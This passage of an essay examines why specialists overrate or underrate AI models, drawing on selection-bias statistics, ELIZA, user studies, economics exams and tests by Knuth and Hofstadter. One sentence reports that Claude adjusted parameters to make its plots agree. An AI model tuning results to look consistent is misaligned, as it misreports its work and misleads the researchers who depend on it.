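A specialist who posts one success and leaves out four failures may move readers towards the higher success rate, although the full record favours the lower one. *Heads I Win, Tails?—Never Heard of Her*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, gives a similar example with a coin that lands on one side two-thirds of the time, though readers don't know which side. Someone flips it ten times and truthfully reports that the fourth, sixth and ninth flips were heads. If they had chosen those three flips before flipping the coin, the chance that it favours heads rises from 50% to 89%. If they report every head and no tails, the other seven flips were tails, and the chance falls to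 6%.

The value of a report therefore depends on how it reached the reader. If a reader asks a colleague before a release to try one problem and report the result either way, a success is worth the full 5 to 1. A post that has spread to thousands of strangers is closer to evidence that at least one of 200 specialists saw a success. Nobody picked Fischer in advance to test Claude 3 Opus, and his post reached the news because he was astonished. Krys's test of whether Claude could find the gluon loophole is stronger evidence, because he reported the prompts that failed as well as the one that worked.

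### The same arithmetic for failures

A model that answers 95% of questions correctly has a 23% chance (1 − 0.95⁵) of failing at least one of five. If each of the 200 specialists asked five questions, about 45 would have a failure to post. Even at 99% accuracy, about 10 would.

Suppose people post only about results that surprise them, so a weak model gets posts about its successes and a strong one gets posts about its mistakes. The model that is right 10% of the time then gets 82 posts of praise, and the model that is right 95% of the time gets 45 complaints. Anyone comparing the two by their posts would rank the weaker model higher, even if specialists had judged every answer correctly.

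A failure on a question chosen in advance is strong evidence, favouring a success rate of 50% over one of 95% by 10 to 1. Learning that the model failed at least once in five tries favours the 50% rate by only 4.3 to 1, and learning that somebody somewhere caught it in a mistake hardly favours that rate at all. The user who complained that Claude could *never* invert musical chords was reporting repeated failure at one task, which is fairly good evidence about chords but very little about anything else.

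### What a small planned test buys

A specialist can avoid much of the selection bias by choosing 20 questions before seeing any answers and reporting all 20 results. Suppose the model gets 14 right, or 70%. Its true success rate could still be some way above or below 70%. Testers can show how far with a 95% interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true rate in about 95% of tests.

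The usual textbook method works badly with so few questions. It estimates the likely error from the score itself, so a perfect score of 20 out of 20 appears to have no error at all. *Position* (2025), which argues against using it with fewer than a few hundred questions, recommends Bayesian intervals or one that Edwin Wilson published in 1927. Wilson's interval contains every true rate p that satisfies

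|s − p| ≤ 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n),

where s is the observed score and n the number of questions. In other words, it keeps each rate that would make the observed score unsurprising. For 14 out of 20 it runs from 48.1% to 85.5%.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) checked how often confidence intervals contain the true rate. With 15 right-or-wrong questions, the Wilson interval contained it 96% of the time. The t interval, a standard alternative, contained it 72% of the time instead of the intended 95%.

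An interval from 48% to 86% leaves open whether the model gets half the questions right or more than four in five. Narrowing it to between 63% and 76% would take 140 right out of 200. But 14 right out of 20 planned questions from one specialist does rule out a rate of 10%, which any number of selected posts could not do. That score is more than 100 million times as likely if the true rate is 50% as it is if the rate is 10%.

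A perfect score on a short test also leaves room for a substantial failure rate. A model that fails 14% of the time gets 20 questions in a row right in about one of every 20 tests, because 0.86²⁰ is about 5%. Wilson's interval, which allows for error in both directions, puts the upper limit on the failure rate at 16% after 20 correct answers out of 20. As a rule of thumb, n successes without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to about 3/n, so showing that a model fails less than 1% of the time takes about 300 questions without a mistake.

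All this assumes that the questions fairly represent the work the specialist cares about. Twenty problems in quantum optics give an interval only for performance in quantum optics. The First Proof project fixes its set of unpublished research problems in advance, which prevents anyone from selecting questions after seeing the answers, but the result still applies only to problems of that kind.

### When one success is enough

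One counterexample is enough to refute a claim that AI cannot do something. If a model produces a correct answer that it could not have copied or reached by luck, then it can do the task, even if a thousand failed attempts went unreported. A long proof is too hard to guess, but a single correct answer on GPQA is not, because guessing gets one in four right.

Erdős problem 728 is a good example. *Resolution of Erdős Problem #728* (2026) describes its solution as the first recognised case of an AI system solving an Erdős problem on its own, with no earlier solution found. The proof is written in Lean, so a computer has checked it. People thought for a while that a human observation had helped the AI, but this was a misunderstanding, and Tao vouched for the system's independence. KoishiChan, a forum user who had often found old solutions to problems that AI was supposed to have solved, searched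 for one here and found nothing.

Problem 397 shows why that search was necessary. GPT-5.2 Pro was producing proofs of Erdős problems in the same month, but *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) reports that Problem 397 had already appeared in a 2012 selection test for China's International Mathematical Olympiad team. Few people would look for an open research problem in a school competition. Many other problems listed as open had also been solved already. Scientific American reported that AI had helped move about 100 Erdős problems into the "solved" column since October 2025, mostly through what it called a souped-up literature search.

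Problem 728 therefore shows only that AI can succeed at such a task. Measuring how often it succeeds requires repeated attempts at the same task, and measuring how widely it succeeds requires many different tasks. In *Mathematics in the age of AI*, Tao (2026) writes the claim about AI's ability with blanks: some tools, at some expense and with some supervision, can do some research tasks in some fields with some success rate. A single success shows that at least one way of filling in the blanks makes the claim true.

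"Can it ever?" and "how often?" can even rank models differently. *Bank-World* (2026) gave AI agents 25 banking tasks and let them try each one eight times. In one setting the results were:

| Model | Tasks passed at least once | Tasks passed all eight times |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 20 | 1 |
| Gemini | 19 | 0 |
| Opus | 17 | 6 |

Opus ranks last on the first count and clearly first on the second. Which count matters depends on how easily the user can recognise a wrong answer. A mathematician can use Lean to reject seven bad proofs and keep the eighth, but a bank that has to check every transaction by hand saves little work.

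The 68 Erdős problems that Adamczewski and Bloom gave to GPT-6 Astra show how much "how often?" can vary within one subject. Besides the planned test, in which the model solved two problems, they made further attempts, some with larger budgets. Across all of these attempts it solved five problems:

- problem 74 in six of six attempts
- problem 126 in four of four
- problem 1, which Erdős called perhaps his first serious problem, in two of four
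- problems 548 and 571 in one of three each

The AI solved five problems, succeeding in 14 of 20 attempts, but failed all 172 attempts on 56 others. Pooling these figures gives a success rate of 7% (14 of 192), which is lower than its rate on any of the five problems it solved.

The model failed all 172 attempts at the 56 problems, about three attempts per problem. Three failures in a row are compatible with a success rate as high as 63% on a given problem, so the model may well be able to solve one or two of them. It is very unlikely to be good at many of them, because 172 failures in a row put its average success rate across these problems below about 2%.

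## Why specialists rate a model too highly

A specialist who counts every attempt can see how much of a success was luck, but can still rate the model too highly by inferring more from its successes than they justify.

### Treating the model as a person

In January 1966 Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, described ELIZA, a program that held typed conversations in English. He named it after the flower seller in *Pygmalion* who learns to talk like a duchess.

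ELIZA had no information about the subjects people raised. As Weizenbaum (1966), in *ELIZA*, explains, it searched each sentence for keywords, took the one with the highest rank, and tried the templates attached to that word until one fitted. For the word "you", one template was

(0 YOU 0 ME),

where each 0 stands for any number of words. It splits "It seems that you hate me" into "It seems that", "you", "hate" and "me". A second rule,

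(WHAT MAKES YOU THINK I 3 YOU),

drops the third part into a stock phrase, and the program types "What makes you think I hate you". Any other verb would get the same treatment. When the program found no keyword, it typed an empty remark or went back to something the user had typed earlier.

Weizenbaum's best-known rules imitated a psychotherapist who mostly reflects patients' words back to them. He chose therapy because a therapist can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the therapist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes the therapist has a reason for asking. The patient credits the therapist with background knowledge, insight and reasoning, all of which, Weizenbaum pointed out, the patient supplies.

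Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built ELIZA to study how people interpret and misinterpret conversation, and never meant to invent the chatbot. Four years before the ELIZA paper, Weizenbaum published an article, "How to make a computer appear intelligent", about a simple board-game strategy that gave "a wonderful illusion of spontaneity".

Weizenbaum expected a program to stop impressing people once they understood its rules and thought, "I could have written that." This didn't happen with everyone. The Open University's *A very brief history of AI* quotes his story about his secretary, who had watched him work on ELIZA for months but still asked him to leave the room after a few exchanges with it.

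The month after Weizenbaum's article came out, the psychiatrist Kenneth Colby and two co-authors proposed using a program of this kind to treat patients in mental hospitals that were short of therapists (Colby, Watt and Gilbert, 1966, *A computer method of psychotherapy*). They thought a single system might handle several hundred patients an hour, because many users could share one computer. According to 99% Invisible's *The ELIZA Effect*, Colby had worked at a large state hospital where patients were lucky to see a therapist once a month.

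The evidence that these experts fell for a trick is fairly weak, though people often tell the story that way. In the passage that The Open University quotes, Colby's group wrote that the program needed more work before clinical use and that a human therapist would help to design and run the system. Colby also knew the technology. Shrager notes that Weizenbaum thanked him in 1963 for advice on SLIP, the programming tools that Weizenbaum later used to write ELIZA. A program might also help some patients without understanding them, though only a trial could show that. Still, much of the plan's appeal came from the resemblance between the program's replies and a therapist's. A therapist who asks a good question has usually understood something about the patient, whereas ELIZA's questions came from templates.

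The roboticist Rodney Brooks, a former director of MIT's computer science and AI laboratory, thinks people make this mistake about AI in general. His example in MIT Technology Review's *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions* (2017) is a photo of people playing Frisbee in a park. A person who can describe the photo can also tell you roughly how far a Frisbee flies and whether you can eat one. The image-labelling programs of the time could produce the description but couldn't tell you either of those things. Brooks says people see a performance and infer the competence that a person would need for it. His "competence" is close to what testers call capability.

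The inference works well on people because they learn easy material before hard material. A physicist who can calculate stimulated emission exactly has spent years on easier physics, so a colleague can safely assume he can do that too. A language model doesn't have to master the easy material first, so the same assumption may be wrong.

When a model writes fluently, people find it hard not to infer that it has broader abilities. *Roboticist Rodney Brooks on generative AI hype* quotes Brooks on how people go from seeing that a model writes well to concluding that it must be able to reason like a person, and then that it must be able to do any white-collar job. *Rodney Brooks’ Three Laws of Artificial Intelligence* calls people's estimates of a system's general competence "wildly overinflated" and adds that language models cannot reason at all. His claim about reasoning now looks wrong, since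 models have solved open mathematical problems with proofs that computers have checked, but his warning about generalising from one task doesn't depend on it.

### Guessing the next answer from the last one

Brooks argued from examples, but *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured the inference directly, calling it the human generalization function. The function takes one question, the model's answer, and a second question, and gives the probability that a person would assign to the model getting the second question right.

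The researchers recruited people through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies. Each participant read a question and estimated how likely a language model was to answer it correctly. The participant then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise the estimate. Each participant judged 15 such pairs of questions. The researchers didn't name any model. They took the questions from two benchmarks, using 79 tasks that ranged from law and literature to logic puzzles.

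In a pilot with random pairs, most people didn't change their estimate, presumably because the two items in most pairs had little to do with each other. The researchers therefore collected judgements in stages. After each stage, they trained BERT, a small language model, to predict which pairs would change people's estimates, then showed the next participants mostly pairs of that kind. They collected 18,972 judgements in total.

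People generalised in fairly consistent ways. Given one pair that had changed people's estimates and one that hadn't, BERT distinguished them correctly about 81% of the time. A simple rule based only on whether the model's first answer was right did so 60% of the time.

This matters because people decide what to use a model for. Vafa and colleagues write a model's performance in use as

Σ h(x | f) · t(x, f(x)),

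where h(x | f) is the share of people's questions to model f that consists of question x, and t is 1 if the model answers it correctly and 0 if it doesn't. A benchmark gives every model the same questions. If one model can answer everything that another can, and more, it can never get the lower score. In use, people may give the stronger model harder questions, and then it can.

In their example, one imaginary model can do arithmetic and nothing else. Another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but, oddly, not single-variable calculus. People soon learn to give the narrow model only arithmetic, which it always gets right. They assume that the other model is good at all mathematics. If they give it equal numbers of all three kinds of question, it is right only two-thirds of the time, even though it can do everything the narrow model can.

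Real models had gaps like this. Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, correctly tracked one player through a series of position swaps in a football team, then failed on a nearly identical problem about another player. People who had seen the correct answer became more confident that the model would solve the second problem.

The researchers then scored eight models on how well people's beliefs matched what each model could do, for users with different standards. Some would use a model if they thought it more than 50% likely to be right, while the most cautious wanted 99%. GPT-4, the strongest of the eight, scored best at the 50% threshold, with 0.569 out of 1. At 99% it scored worst, with 0.379, while Alpaca, a much weaker model, scored best, with 0.392.

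This reversal is less dramatic than it sounds. At the 99% threshold, a wrong answer counts 99 times as much as a right one, so the score is very nearly the average chance of failure that people assigned to questions the model got wrong. A score of 0.38 or 0.39 means that, on average, they gave the model a little over a 60% chance of success on those questions. This held for all eight models, and GPT-4 and Alpaca differed by only a point or two. Vafa and colleagues also took these beliefs from BERT's predictions, using 500 sampled pairs of questions, rather than asking people about each model. Their data are fairly good evidence that people expected success on questions the models failed, but much weaker evidence that people overrated the strongest model most.

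All eight models are now obsolete, so the ranking is only of historical interest. But Epoch AI's test with an IKEA kit showed that newer models still have uneven abilities.

It is hard to say whether specialists would do better than Prolific participants. They know much more about which questions in their field are hard, but they learned this by watching students and colleagues struggle, so it may make them more confident about a pattern that holds only for people.

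### What people heard about the model beforehand

A specialist who tries a new model has usually heard about it already. In *Rating the Pitch, Not the Product*, Morabito, McDonald and colleagues (2026) separated a model's reputation from its ability by misleading people about which model they were using.

In the experiment, published in July, 162 online workers each used one of six models: OpenAI's GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-5, and three successive generations of Anthropic's Claude. Before starting, each participant read a page that gave a model's name, release year and ability scores. A third read an accurate page. Another third read about a stronger model than the one they had, so someone using GPT-3.5 might believe it was GPT-5. The rest read about a weaker one.

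Everyone then did three tasks with the model's help. They tried to recreate a picture, wrote a message about a sales job, and made up funny phrases from sets of initials. GPT-5 scored the work against a rubric, a list of what good work must contain.

The quality of the work followed the real model. Each step up from an older model to a newer one raised the score by 0.44 standard deviations, while the description had no detectable effect. Opinions of the model behaved differently. Before anyone had used it, the average rating of its intelligence, out of 7, was

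- 5.46 among people who had read about a stronger model
- 5.33 among people who had read the truth
- 4.79 among people who had read about a weaker one.

After three tasks the groups had moved closer together, but they still differed. Changes in participants' opinions had almost nothing to do with the quality of the work. On the study's two scales, an increase of one standard deviation in quality went with changes of −0.01 and 0.11, neither reliably different from zero. The same increase in how well the model met participants' expectations went with rises of 0.47 and 0.50. Participants who had become more confident about working with the model also rated it higher, but that confidence was only loosely related to how well they did.

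The description also changed how people worked. When making up phrases, participants who thought they had a stronger model sent more messages, and shorter ones, and the phrases they submitted were about twice as close to the model's wording. They seem to have left more of the work to the model.

These results are weaker evidence for hype than the paper's title suggests. Overselling a model raised its initial rating by only 0.13 points compared with an honest description, which could easily be chance with 54 people in each group. Underselling lowered it by 0.54, so the experiment shows more clearly that a poor reputation lowers ratings than that a good one raises them. It also supports the point that low expectations can lead to a glowing report, since people who believed they had an old model thought better of it after using it.

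The finding that quality hardly mattered has two problems. First, GPT-5's scores agreed with those of human raters about as well as the raters agreed with one another, with correlations of only around 0.3. Noise like this can hide a real relationship, so quality may affect opinions more than the figures suggest. Second, "did the model meet your expectations?" is similar to "has your opinion of it gone up?", so a strong link between the answers isn't very surprising. Morabito and colleagues reply that they asked the two questions at different times and on different scales.

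Online workers who make up jokes also differ from a physicist who checks a proof. A joke has no correct score, but a physicist can find a wrong sign, so the physicist's opinion should follow the quality of the work more closely. Specialists may also use a model for weeks, while these participants had a single session. However, the descriptions swayed frequent chatbot users as much as everyone else. The experiment didn't test the effect of expertise in the subject of the task.

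The description changed people's behaviour most on the joke task, which was the most open-ended of the three. It also always came last, so the effect may have grown over the session. If open-endedness was the cause, specialists should be most vulnerable when judging something that has no definite standard, such as whether a research idea is promising.

### Judging work by reading it

Si, Yang and Hashimoto (2024), in *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?*, asked specialists to make this judgement. They recruited 49 researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science that deals with human language, and had each write a project proposal on getting better results from language models through prompts. A program built on Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote proposals on the same topics. It generated 4,000 rough ideas per topic, only about 200 of them distinct, and ranked them to find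 the best.

A language model rewrote all the proposals in one style, and experts in a small trial then did no better than chance at telling which ones came from AI. Next, 79 researchers rated the proposals without knowing whether a person or a model had written them. They gave the AI ideas an average of 5.64 out of 10 for novelty and the experts' ideas 4.84, a statistically significant difference. The overall scores, 4.85 for the AI ideas and 4.68 for the experts', did not differ significantly.

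The human ideas were not the experts' best, since most of the writers came up with theirs on the spot and, on average, ranked them in the top 43% of their own past ideas, which is close to the middle. The reviewers also disagreed often. When the researchers used half of the reviewers to pick out the best and worst quarters of the ideas, the other half agreed 56% of the time, compared with the 50% expected by chance. Averaging nearly 300 reviews can still reveal a difference between two groups of ideas, but one specialist's opinion of one idea is weak evidence of its quality.

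Reviewers also gave little weight to whether a project could be done. Their overall scores closely followed how exciting and novel they found an idea, and had almost no correlation with their ratings of its feasibility.

In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out the ideas, 19 from experts and 24 from AI. They gave each researcher a random idea from that person's preferred topics, without saying where it came from. The researchers spent an average of 103 hours on each project and wrote a short paper about the results. They could change details of the experiments but not the proposed method. Another 58 specialists then reviewed the papers and code, also without knowing the source of the ideas.

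| Average score out of 10 | Experts' ideas, as proposals | Experts' ideas, carried out | AI ideas, as proposals | AI ideas, carried out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novelty | 4.91 | 4.90 | 5.78 | 4.73 |
| Excitement | 4.40 | 4.48 | 5.65 | 3.90 |
| Effectiveness | 4.83 | 4.78 | 6.00 | 4.13 |
| Overall | 4.60 | 3.97 | 5.38 | 3.41 |

Scores fell significantly further for the AI ideas than for the experts' ideas on all four measures. The AI ideas ended up behind on every measure, but with only 43 projects, none of those final gaps was statistically significant. Three of the gaps become significant if each of the 181 reviews counts as separate evidence, but this overstates the evidence because the four or five reviews of each project share its strengths and weaknesses. The study therefore shows that specialists had overrated the AI ideas when they read them, but not that the experts' ideas were better.

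The scores fell because reviewers who saw the results could check whether the method worked. Reviewers who read a proposal had to guess, and some said outright that they were assuming it would work. Those who saw the results also noticed missing comparisons, unsuitable measures and high computing costs, which readers of the proposals had almost entirely overlooked.

Some of the AI proposals also called for more work than anyone could finish in three months. One proposal called for native speakers of several languages to judge a model's answers, which a reviewer singled out as a possible major contribution. The researcher who carried out the project used a language model as the judge instead, and another reviewer then complained about the lack of human judges. Researchers replaced human judges in this way for six of the AI ideas and none of the experts' ideas. Leaving those six out doesn't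 change the main result.

A difference in effort may explain part of the fall. People worked on the AI ideas for an average of 94 hours and on the experts' ideas for 113, although reviewers rated the code equally good. The studies also cover only one kind of research and a model from 2024. Newer models may well have better ideas, but reading a proposal would still be no better a way to find out whether it works.

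Novelty ratings fell after the proposals were carried out, even though the methods stayed the same. Reviewers probably let disappointing results lower their opinion of an idea's originality, and earlier reviewers may have let an exciting proposal raise it.

A reader can also miss that an idea is old. Gupta and Pruthi (2025), in *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, told 13 experts to assume that AI-written research had copied from somewhere and to look for the source. The experts examined 50 documents:

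- 36 new proposals from a slightly cheaper version of Si and colleagues' program
- four proposals that Si and colleagues had published as examples
- ten papers by The AI Scientist, a system that writes whole research papers.

In 12 of the 50 (24%), the experts found that the method either matched existing work almost step for step or borrowed a large part from two or three papers without credit, and the people who wrote the earlier papers agreed. The experts judged another six cases the same way, but Gupta and Pruthi couldn't get confirmation. Including those six brings the share to 36%.

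One of Si and colleagues' published examples proposed measuring a language model's uncertainty with a "resonance graph". A 2023 paper had described the same method, calling the graph a "weighted adjacency matrix", and its authors confirmed the match. Reviewers in the original study hadn't noticed it, although novelty was one of their rating criteria and 80 of their 298 reviews linked to earlier papers. Turnitin, a widely used plagiarism checker, didn't find the source of any of the 12 confirmed cases either, probably because it looks for matching text and the AI had reworded everything.

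People who expect copying may see it where there is none. In four cases the earlier papers' authors lowered the experts' score by two points or more on a five-point scale, and those authors may be quick to see their own ideas in other people's work. More importantly, nobody searched human proposals in the same way. Researchers often borrow from one another, so we can't infer from the 24% whether AI copies more than people do. The result does show that specialists can miss a close match when they read for quality and find it when they look for a source.

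### Specialists chosen by the company

Companies often publish praise from specialists when they release a model or announce a result. The company decides whom to ask and which sentences to print, so the selection can mislead even if every quotation is honest. Suppose a model would impress only a quarter of specialists. If the company shows it to 20 of them, it has about a 91% chance of finding at least three who are impressed, and three quotations are enough for an announcement. Social media also favours successes, but specialists can post there without anyone's approval.

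A specialist's interest in a program's success need not be financial. Colby had turned to computers hoping to learn about neurotic behaviour, so a program that could hold a therapist's side of a conversation was good news for his research. Two experts disagreed about Claude 3's remark on the pizza sentence, and only the one who was impressed worked for Anthropic. Two people are too few to show a pattern, but readers should know where each worked.

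OpenAI's announcement of the gluon formula is a well-documented case. It quoted two outside physicists, Craig and Arkani-Hamed, and both were favourable. Craig later took a position at OpenAI, but nothing suggests that this influenced what he said. Still, someone who read only the announcement couldn't tell whether OpenAI had also asked physicists who were less impressed.

Krys is a useful check on the announcement because he wrote about the paper on his own initiative. He was impressed too, so the announcement's praise doesn't seem to have misrepresented the result. But he also tested what a model couldn't do without help, which a company has little reason to look for.

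## Why specialists rate a model too low

Specialists also read too much into failures. Sometimes the model they tried was weak or badly set up. Sometimes they judged it correctly but kept the same opinion after a better model had replaced it.

### Four economics exams

Bryan Caplan, an economist at George Mason University, gave ChatGPT his autumn 2022 midterm in labour economics and graded it a D. The result fitted his doubts about AI. In *AI Bet!*, he estimated that at least 95% of new technologies grossly overpromise and underdeliver, and compared the enthusiasm for AI to mass hysteria. In January 2023 he bet Matthew Barnett, a researcher at Epoch AI, $500 that by 30 January 2029 no AI would earn an A on at least five of his six latest midterms.

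GPT-4 came out within three months, and a reader of Caplan's blog gave it the same exam. It scored 73 out of 100, an A, which would have been the fourth-highest score in the class. In *GPT Retakes My Midterm and Gets an A*, Caplan wrote that he would have expected a C that year, a B in three years, and a mix of As and Bs by 2029.

Caplan first suspected contamination, since he had written about the exam on his blog, but friends assured him that GPT-4 had no new training data. A fresh exam was a better check, and *GPT-4 Takes a New Midterm and Gets an A* reports that Caplan gave GPT-4 74 out of 90 on it, where 50 was enough for an A. In *GPT-4 takes Bryan Caplan's midterm and gets an A*, Barnett ran GPT-4 on the first exam once, without hints, and also gave it an A, though he is not an economist and had bet on the result.

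GPT-4 may have earned part of its A from memory. It got full marks on two questions about what the economists Paul Krugman and Steven Landsburg had written, but only 3 out of 10 on whether licensing car mechanics raises their wages, which requires only supply and demand to answer. Without the Krugman and Landsburg questions, it would have scored 53 out of 80, or 66%, still an A on Caplan's scale.

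Landsburg had just tested ChatGPT on questions from his own second-year course at the University of Rochester, and it scored zero. Several readers told him he must have used an old version. One of them ran the exam on GPT-4, which scored 4 out of 90, according to *GPT-4 Fails Economics* (2023), a post on Landsburg's blog, The Big Questions. An outdated model therefore explains Caplan's low rating but not Landsburg's.

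That same spring, *ChatGPT has Aced the Test of Understanding in College Economics* (Geerling, Mateer and colleagues, 2023) compared ChatGPT with American students who had just finished an introductory course.

| Exam | ChatGPT | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Caplan's labour economics midterm | D | 73 out of 100, an A |
| Caplan's new midterm | no result | 74 out of 90, an A |
| Landsburg's exam | 0 out of 90 | 4 out of 90 |
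| Test of Understanding in College Economics | 91st percentile in microeconomics, 99th in macroeconomics | no result |

Someone who saw only one row would form a confident but misleading opinion of how well these models knew economics. A standardised test covers what most courses teach, while a professor can write questions on which the textbook answer loses marks. Each professor could correctly judge how a model did on his own exam and still misjudge how well it knew the subject.

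Caplan publicly changed his mind as soon as the grade came in, and put his chance of winning the bet at 10 to 15%. His base rate was a reasonable starting point, but one of his readers pointed out that somebody who predicts failure for every new technology will be right 95% of the time and miss every important one. Barnett had made a similar mistake in a separate bet on slow AI progress. In a comment on Manifold's *Will Matthew and Tamay win their bet on longer AI timelines*, he wrote that his timelines "were simply too long".

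### Poor elicitation

GPT-4 may have lost some marks because of the format of Caplan's exam, which asks for "true" or "false" and then an explanation. GPT-4 had no private working space, so it had to give its verdict in the first word and reason afterwards. Another of Caplan's readers suggested asking for the relevant points first and the verdict last. GPT-4 got four of the six verdicts right and lost 13 marks on the other two. Reordering the answer might not have saved those marks, but testing it would have required only one more sentence in the prompt.

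Newer models reason before they answer, but the setup can still greatly affect their scores. ARC-AGI-3 tests whether a model can work out the rules of unfamiliar games by playing them. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, from ARC Prize, reports that the model scored 62.7% with the standard setup, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep. With a setup that also preserved its earlier reasoning, it scored 99.9%, and the run cost $19,000 instead of $26,000.

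Tools can matter more than extra attempts. *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* examines which problems various models had ever solved on FrontierMath, Epoch AI's benchmark of very hard mathematics. It reports that 32 runs of GPT-5 produced only one solution that no other run had found. Sixteen runs of ChatGPT Agent, the only model in the comparison that could search the web, produced 14 such solutions.

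A specialist who will only use a plain chat window has good reason to test a model that way, but would be wrong to report the result as the limit of what the model can do.

### Hofstadter's nonsense questions

In June 2022 the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter wrote in *The Economist* that he and David Bender had asked GPT-3 absurd questions. One was when Egypt had been carried across the Golden Gate Bridge for the second time, and GPT-3 gave a date. Hofstadter saw a "mind-boggling hollowness" behind its fluent answers.

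The failure was real, but it has two possible explanations. GPT-3 may have had no concept of a bridge or a country. Or it may have been able to detect the nonsense but answered anyway, because it was trained to continue text in a likely way and almost every question in its training text is sensible. *Contra Hofstadter on GPT-3 Nonsense*, a LessWrong post by the user rictic, tested the second explanation by instructing GPT-3 to answer nonsense questions with "yo be real", and GPT-3 often did so.

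Davis (2022), a computer scientist at New York University, suspected that GPT-3 was only separating ordinary questions from unusual ones. A trial by one of rictic's readers supports him. GPT-3 answered "yo be real" to the obscure but sensible question of who President Warren Harding's great-grandparents were. Another reader repeated the questions, had the software choose the best of 20 candidate answers, and got more careful replies, such as that no record existed of Galileo visiting San Marino.

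Another objection is that the instruction made the job much easier. Suppose GPT-3 starts by giving each question a 1 in 10,000 chance of being nonsense. To raise that to 80% for a particular question, it needs evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 40,000 to 1. If the prompt includes a warning that a third of the questions may be nonsense, a ratio of 8 to 1 is enough. The fact that "Egypt" and "transported" seldom occur together could provide that much evidence, even if GPT-3 understood neither word. The prompt therefore showed that Hofstadter had underrated GPT-3 somewhat, but not that it understood his questions as a person would.

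ChatGPT, the next model, mostly ended the argument. It came out less than six months after Hofstadter's article, and users reported that it handled his examples correctly without being warned first. But the examples had been public all that time, so OpenAI could have trained on them. *Is OpenAI cooking the books on GPT-3* (2022) raised the same suspicion about other published failures, after OpenAI disclosed that about 40 contractors labelled its training data. The disclosure is weak evidence that OpenAI patched individual answers, since labelled examples also teach a model general habits. A tester can avoid the problem by writing new questions of the same kind.

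A retest should also include questions that the old model got right. The blogger Scott Alexander once repeated only the questions that GPT-3 had failed in 2020, and *Experiments in Commonsense Reasoning in GPT-3* (2022) objects that this could show improvement but never decline. When asked how many frogs are on a log after two of six leave and three join, GPT-3 correctly answered seven in 2020 but answered five in 2022.

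Hofstadter revised his view within about a year. He had thought that anything like a human mind was hundreds of years away. The AI blog Planned Obsolescence quoted him in 2023 as saying that the progress "completely caught me off guard".

### Knuth's twenty questions

Donald Knuth, the Stanford computer scientist who wrote *The Art of Computer Programming*, tested ChatGPT in April 2023. He wrote 20 questions before seeing any answers and had a graduate student type them in. Several were trick questions, such as whether the NASDAQ would rise on a Saturday, when the exchange is closed, and where in Japan the sun would be directly overhead on 4 July.

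Knuth (2023) called ChatGPT's responses "extremely impressive" and thought the prose better than 99% of what people write. When he asked for a sentence of five-letter words and only five of the eight words had five letters, he remarked that most people would do worse. But ChatGPT's confident inventions bothered him. It told him that Leon Uris's novel *The Haj* had 51 chapters and an epilogue, and it gave a title and a chapter count for each part. The book has 77 chapters and no epilogue. Knuth observed that only someone who knew the book would doubt the answer. He concluded that the subject was "emphatically not for me" and that he would work on things that were authentic and trustworthy.

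GPT-4 was available by then. In May a programmer gave it the same questions and posted the answers as *"Don Knuth Plays with ChatGPT" but with ChatGPT-4* (Jessime, 2023). Its training data ended in September 2021, so the data could not have included the questions. Its answers were right that the stock market closes at weekends and that the sun would not be overhead in Japan that day. It wrote an essay without the word "the", which ChatGPT had managed for only one paragraph. But it wrongly gave *The Haj* eight chapters, and its sentence of five-letter words included the six-letter "spells".

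Knuth saw some of this improvement himself. That same month the physicist Stephen Wolfram gave one of Knuth's programming questions to GPT-4, and Knuth added the reply to his page, calling it the best possible answer. He still stayed away from the subject, but his verdict had been partly about how he wanted to spend his time.

### How much a flaw should count

Users may talk more about a model's flaws as the model improves. An editor writes more comments on a promising manuscript than on a hopeless one, so anyone who took more comments to mean a worse manuscript would rank the hopeless one higher. A specialist who uses a model every day can similarly pay so much attention to its remaining flaws that she overlooks how much it has improved and expects too little of the next one.

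People also underrate a model because they give it more work as it improves. Suppose a programmer gives a model 20 tasks a day and it fails four. A year later its failure rate has fallen from 20% to 2%, so she gives it 200 tasks a day. It still fails four a day, and she finds it as annoying as before.

The evidence for this bias is mostly engineers' reports of their own frustration, and their low ratings may be right. For someone who wants to hand over a whole job, the last 1% of reliability matters most, because small error rates compound over many steps. If a job has 100 steps and the model gets each one right 99% of the time, it finishes without a mistake only 37% of the time. At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

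A flaw can also reveal how a model produced the work that looked good. Schwartz's discovery that Claude had adjusted parameters to make its plots agree was more informative than his first impression of its 20-page draft, because it made all the other plots suspect. ChatGPT's invented chapters of *The Haj* similarly cast doubt on its other claims, because it wrote them in the style it used for facts. One six-letter word in a sentence of five-letter words doesn't cast doubt on the model's other work in this way.

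Critics can also hold a model to a standard they wouldn't apply to a colleague. In the discussion of Hofstadter's questions, one reader gave GPT-3 riddles that people often get wrong. If a red house is made of red bricks and a blue house of blue bricks, what is a greenhouse made of? GPT-3 answered glass. The reader admitted picking riddles that GPT-3 would probably pass, so this doesn't show that it was better than people at trick questions. But Hofstadter had chosen his questions to expose GPT-3's weaknesses. A fair comparison would give both sets of questions to GPT-3 and to people, and report a human baseline, the score that people of a stated skill reach under the same conditions.

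Sometimes the stricter standard is justified. A colleague who doesn't know how many chapters a novel has will usually say so, but ChatGPT in 2023 often didn't.

### Claude's Cycles

Nearly three years after his twenty questions, Knuth opened his note *Claude's Cycles* (2026) with the words "Shock! Shock!" Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks, and he wrote that he would have to revise his opinions about generative AI "one of these days".

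The problem concerns a cube of m × m × m points, each with coordinates i, j and k that run from 0 to m − 1. Three one-way arrows leave every point, and each raises a different coordinate by 1, going back to 0 after m − 1. Knuth wanted a rule for dividing all the arrows into three closed routes, each passing through every point exactly once. He had solved the problem for m = 3, and his friend Filip Stappers had found solutions by computer for every m from 4 to 16, but neither had a general rule.

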